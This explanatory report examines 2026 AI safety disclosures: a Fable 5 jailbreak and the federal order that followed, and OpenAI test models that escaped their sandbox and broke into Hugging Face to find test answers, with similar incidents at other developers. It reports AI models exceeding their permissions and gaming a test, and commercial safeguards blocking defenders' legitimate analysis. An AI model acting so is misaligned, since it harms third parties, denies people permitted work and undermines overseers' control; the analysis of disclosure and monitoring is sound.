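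According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day. On Friday the government told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. It then forbade Anthropic to let any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States.

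Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by ten that night it had switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

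#### The charge of over-reaction

Security researchers objected within days. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter saying the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it" (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)). Nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed it (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*). The jailbreak let Fable 5 write short demonstrations that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on these, but security teams use them every day to understand and fix flaws. The signatories said several other models, including Chinese ones, could write them too.

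In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that every model it later tested, including some much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report. Officials did not have that result on 12 June and should not be judged as if they did, but they could have got it quickly. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that GPT-5.5 had the same level of ability, and the Commerce Department has its own centre for testing AI models. A minister should surely run a quick check before shutting off a product with, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of users, just as an engineer should before raising the alarm.

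The administration gives a different account. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix or withdraw the model, that he had refused, and that they issued the order reluctantly (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic itself had said in April that a model of this class was too dangerous to release. An official who believed that warning had reason to act quickly when one of the company's biggest investors reported a flaw in the safeguards.

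The order, however, makes more sense as a response to an older worry about who abroad was using these models than as a response to a jailbreak. It did not bar American criminals from using Fable 5, and it also covered Mythos 5, which the jailbreak gave nobody access to. Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list that officials had approved, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic's relations with the government had been bad since the dispute over the Pentagon's contract.

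Jassy's warning triggered the order but was probably not its only cause. If officials had trusted Anthropic, the same phone call might have led to a request for tests. The order may have been more reasonable than it looks if officials had secret evidence about foreign access. On the public evidence about the jailbreak, the researchers' charge is well founded.

#### What the order cost and gained

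Defenders lost access to the models at a bad time. In *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a former deputy national cyber director told Bloomberg Government that the restriction left even less time to strengthen systems before attackers caught up. On 22 June, when American organisations still could not use two of the strongest models for defence, intelligence agencies from the United States and four allied countries warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months and urged organisations to defend themselves with AI, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026).

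There were some gains. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, promised the government earlier access to new models, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale of jailbreak severity. The first question on the draft scale is how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, which officials had not established for the reported technique by 12 June. But Anthropic could have agreed to all of this without an 18-day shutdown, and the new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

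The order was reversible, which counts in its favour, but its effect on the next person who finds a jailbreak may last longer. Amazon had followed the usual practice and told the developer, and then its chief executive mentioned the matter to officials who asked to hear more. Some Amazon employees now joke that the company "snitched". Another company in the same position might tell only the developer.

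### The break-ins during tests

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it published a *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reporting that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers and reached some internal datasets and passwords. The company did not know whose model was responsible. It advised users to change their access codes and check their accounts for unusual activity, and said it was still working out whether any customer data was affected.

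Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced. Without being told to, the models got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with a technical report on 26 August. The account of the June alert below relies on the description of that report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

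| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw a model using an improvised message board, and some models reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff on call decided not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, then made repairs and resumed testing |
| 11–12 July | The models broke into Hugging Face |
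| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it traced the break-in to its own models |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full findings, including the signs from May |

OpenAI announced the break-in within a day of learning that its models were responsible. The serious delay came before that, as about eight weeks passed between the first signs and the announcement, and the break-in happened towards the end of that period. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", though Axios quotes the technical report as using the weaker "could have".

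OpenAI adds that it says this with the benefit of hindsight. Nobody in May could have known that the models would attack Hugging Face. But a team saw the models reach the internet, which they were not supposed to do, and that alone was a good reason to stop and look.

Fear of public alarm doesn't appear to explain the delay. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May, so the failure to disclose happened inside the company. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has improved the monitoring since July, knowing what to look for.

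OpenAI's first announcement needed corrections. A week later the company said that the more capable of the two models was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that the models had also got into accounts on four other services. The signs from May did not become public until August, and outsiders can't tell how much of this OpenAI already knew on 21 July. Publishing quickly and correcting later still seems better than waiting five weeks for a complete report. Hugging Face had told its users that it did not know whose model had attacked it, and they learned the answer from the early announcement.

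In the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic made its first announcement on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's, and had reported four incidents by 9 September. It said in its September assessment that a mistake had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in a simulation. The Indian Express reported that month that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. OpenAI's announcement probably prompted the others to search their records, though the timing doesn't prove it. If it did, this was one of the most useful effects of any of these disclosures.

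Hugging Face's notice also offers some evidence on the June dispute. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff had to use GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, instead. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose safeguards had blocked the work, so Anthropic's new filter may not have been involved. But security researchers had warned in June about defenders losing tools in this way, and a month later some defenders lost them during an attack.

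### Who was frightened and who never heard

People make two opposing complaints about these disclosures, both based mostly on anecdote. Some say the disclosures frighten the public, as Goldman worried when she asked whether openness had to mean scaring people "out of their minds". Others, who work on AI risk, say that companies write mainly for regulators, customers and specialists, and that hardly anyone else has heard of the Hugging Face break-in.

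OpenAI's July announcement led to new calls for curbs on AI, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. The day after the August report, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, called for a surge in cyber defence. They asked AI companies to give money, training and access to the people who protect critical infrastructure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*.

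Lawyers, officials and executives took these actions, and there is no comparable record of households doing anything harmful. In the comments under Hugging Face's notice, a couple of readers compared the attack to a *Terminator* film, one asked how to get notice of future incidents, and another asked how much hardware a small firm would need to investigate a similar attack. This audience was tiny and unusually technical, but its members looked for more information, as people generally do after a warning.

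The two complaints are compatible, because those alarmed in 2026 were largely the few who had heard. This may not matter much for protection. In April a bank could look for flaws in its systems, but a household could do little except install updates as usual. Hugging Face's users could take action, and they received direct instructions. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert told readers in 2025 that people like him are the ones who need this kind of information, and Goldman quotes him as conceding that they are "a minority".

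The public's lack of awareness matters more for accountability, because voters who have never heard of the break-ins cannot ask why four large developers let their models into other companies' computers, or whether the government's testing is any good. The encryption warnings of December were the first of these disclosures to address ordinary users directly, and it is too early to know how many noticed.

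The June order reached far more people than any warning had, but only because a product they were using disappeared. Clarke and Chess suggest that people in power may be the ones who panic, which fits this case better than any theory about the public. Strictly, though, an export order issued after a phone call is an over-reaction, not a panic.

### Which effects came from disclosure

Some of these effects would have followed even if the people who knew about the hazards had kept quiet. Others would have followed from a private warning alone, and the rest required publication.

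| Case | Would probably have happened anyway | Needed only a private warning | Needed publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Misuse of later, stronger models | Studies by OpenAI's research partners | The dispute over hype, and the Brown copy |
| Blackmail test | Stricter safeguards at launch | None known | Headlines, and some users' distrust |
| Mythos Preview | Other models catching up | Partners' repairs, and briefings for banks | The dispute over hype, and warnings to everyone outside the partnership |
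| Fable 5 jailbreak | Other models offering the same help | The new filter, and the federal order | The open letter against the order |
| Hugging Face break-in | Damage and repairs at both companies | Repair of the outside software the models had exploited | Advice to users, the calls for curbs, and probably other developers' disclosures |

Where each item belongs is a matter of judgement, and some placements are doubtful. OpenAI paused part of its training after the break-in and delayed its next model. It had good reasons to do both even if nobody outside had known, but publicity may have lengthened the pause. The partners could have made their repairs in secret, though total secrecy was impossible after the leak in March.

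The federal order is the clearest case of serious over-reaction here, and it followed a private warning. Keeping the jailbreak from the public did not prevent the order. Publication helped limit the damage, because outside researchers could then compare Amazon's finding with what other models do and tell the government it had made a mistake. But the government never said that this changed its mind, and it was negotiating with Anthropic throughout.

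The subpoena is part of the state's investigation of the break-in, and OpenAI's disclosure only let the state ask better questions. But the subpoena is also easy to misread as a penalty for disclosure. OpenAI's critics learned about the missed signals because OpenAI published them, so a lawyer might advise the next company to publish less. If that advice spreads, the harm will be real but almost impossible to measure, since nobody can count the reports that companies decide not to write.

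Misuse is the hardest effect to trace. Each of the 2026 announcements gave attackers some information, if only that the current models were worth trying. None of the accounts of these cases identifies an attack prompted by a disclosure, but attackers seldom explain where they got their ideas. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. If they do, it will be very difficult to tell how many resulted from the companies' announcements and how many from improvements in the models.
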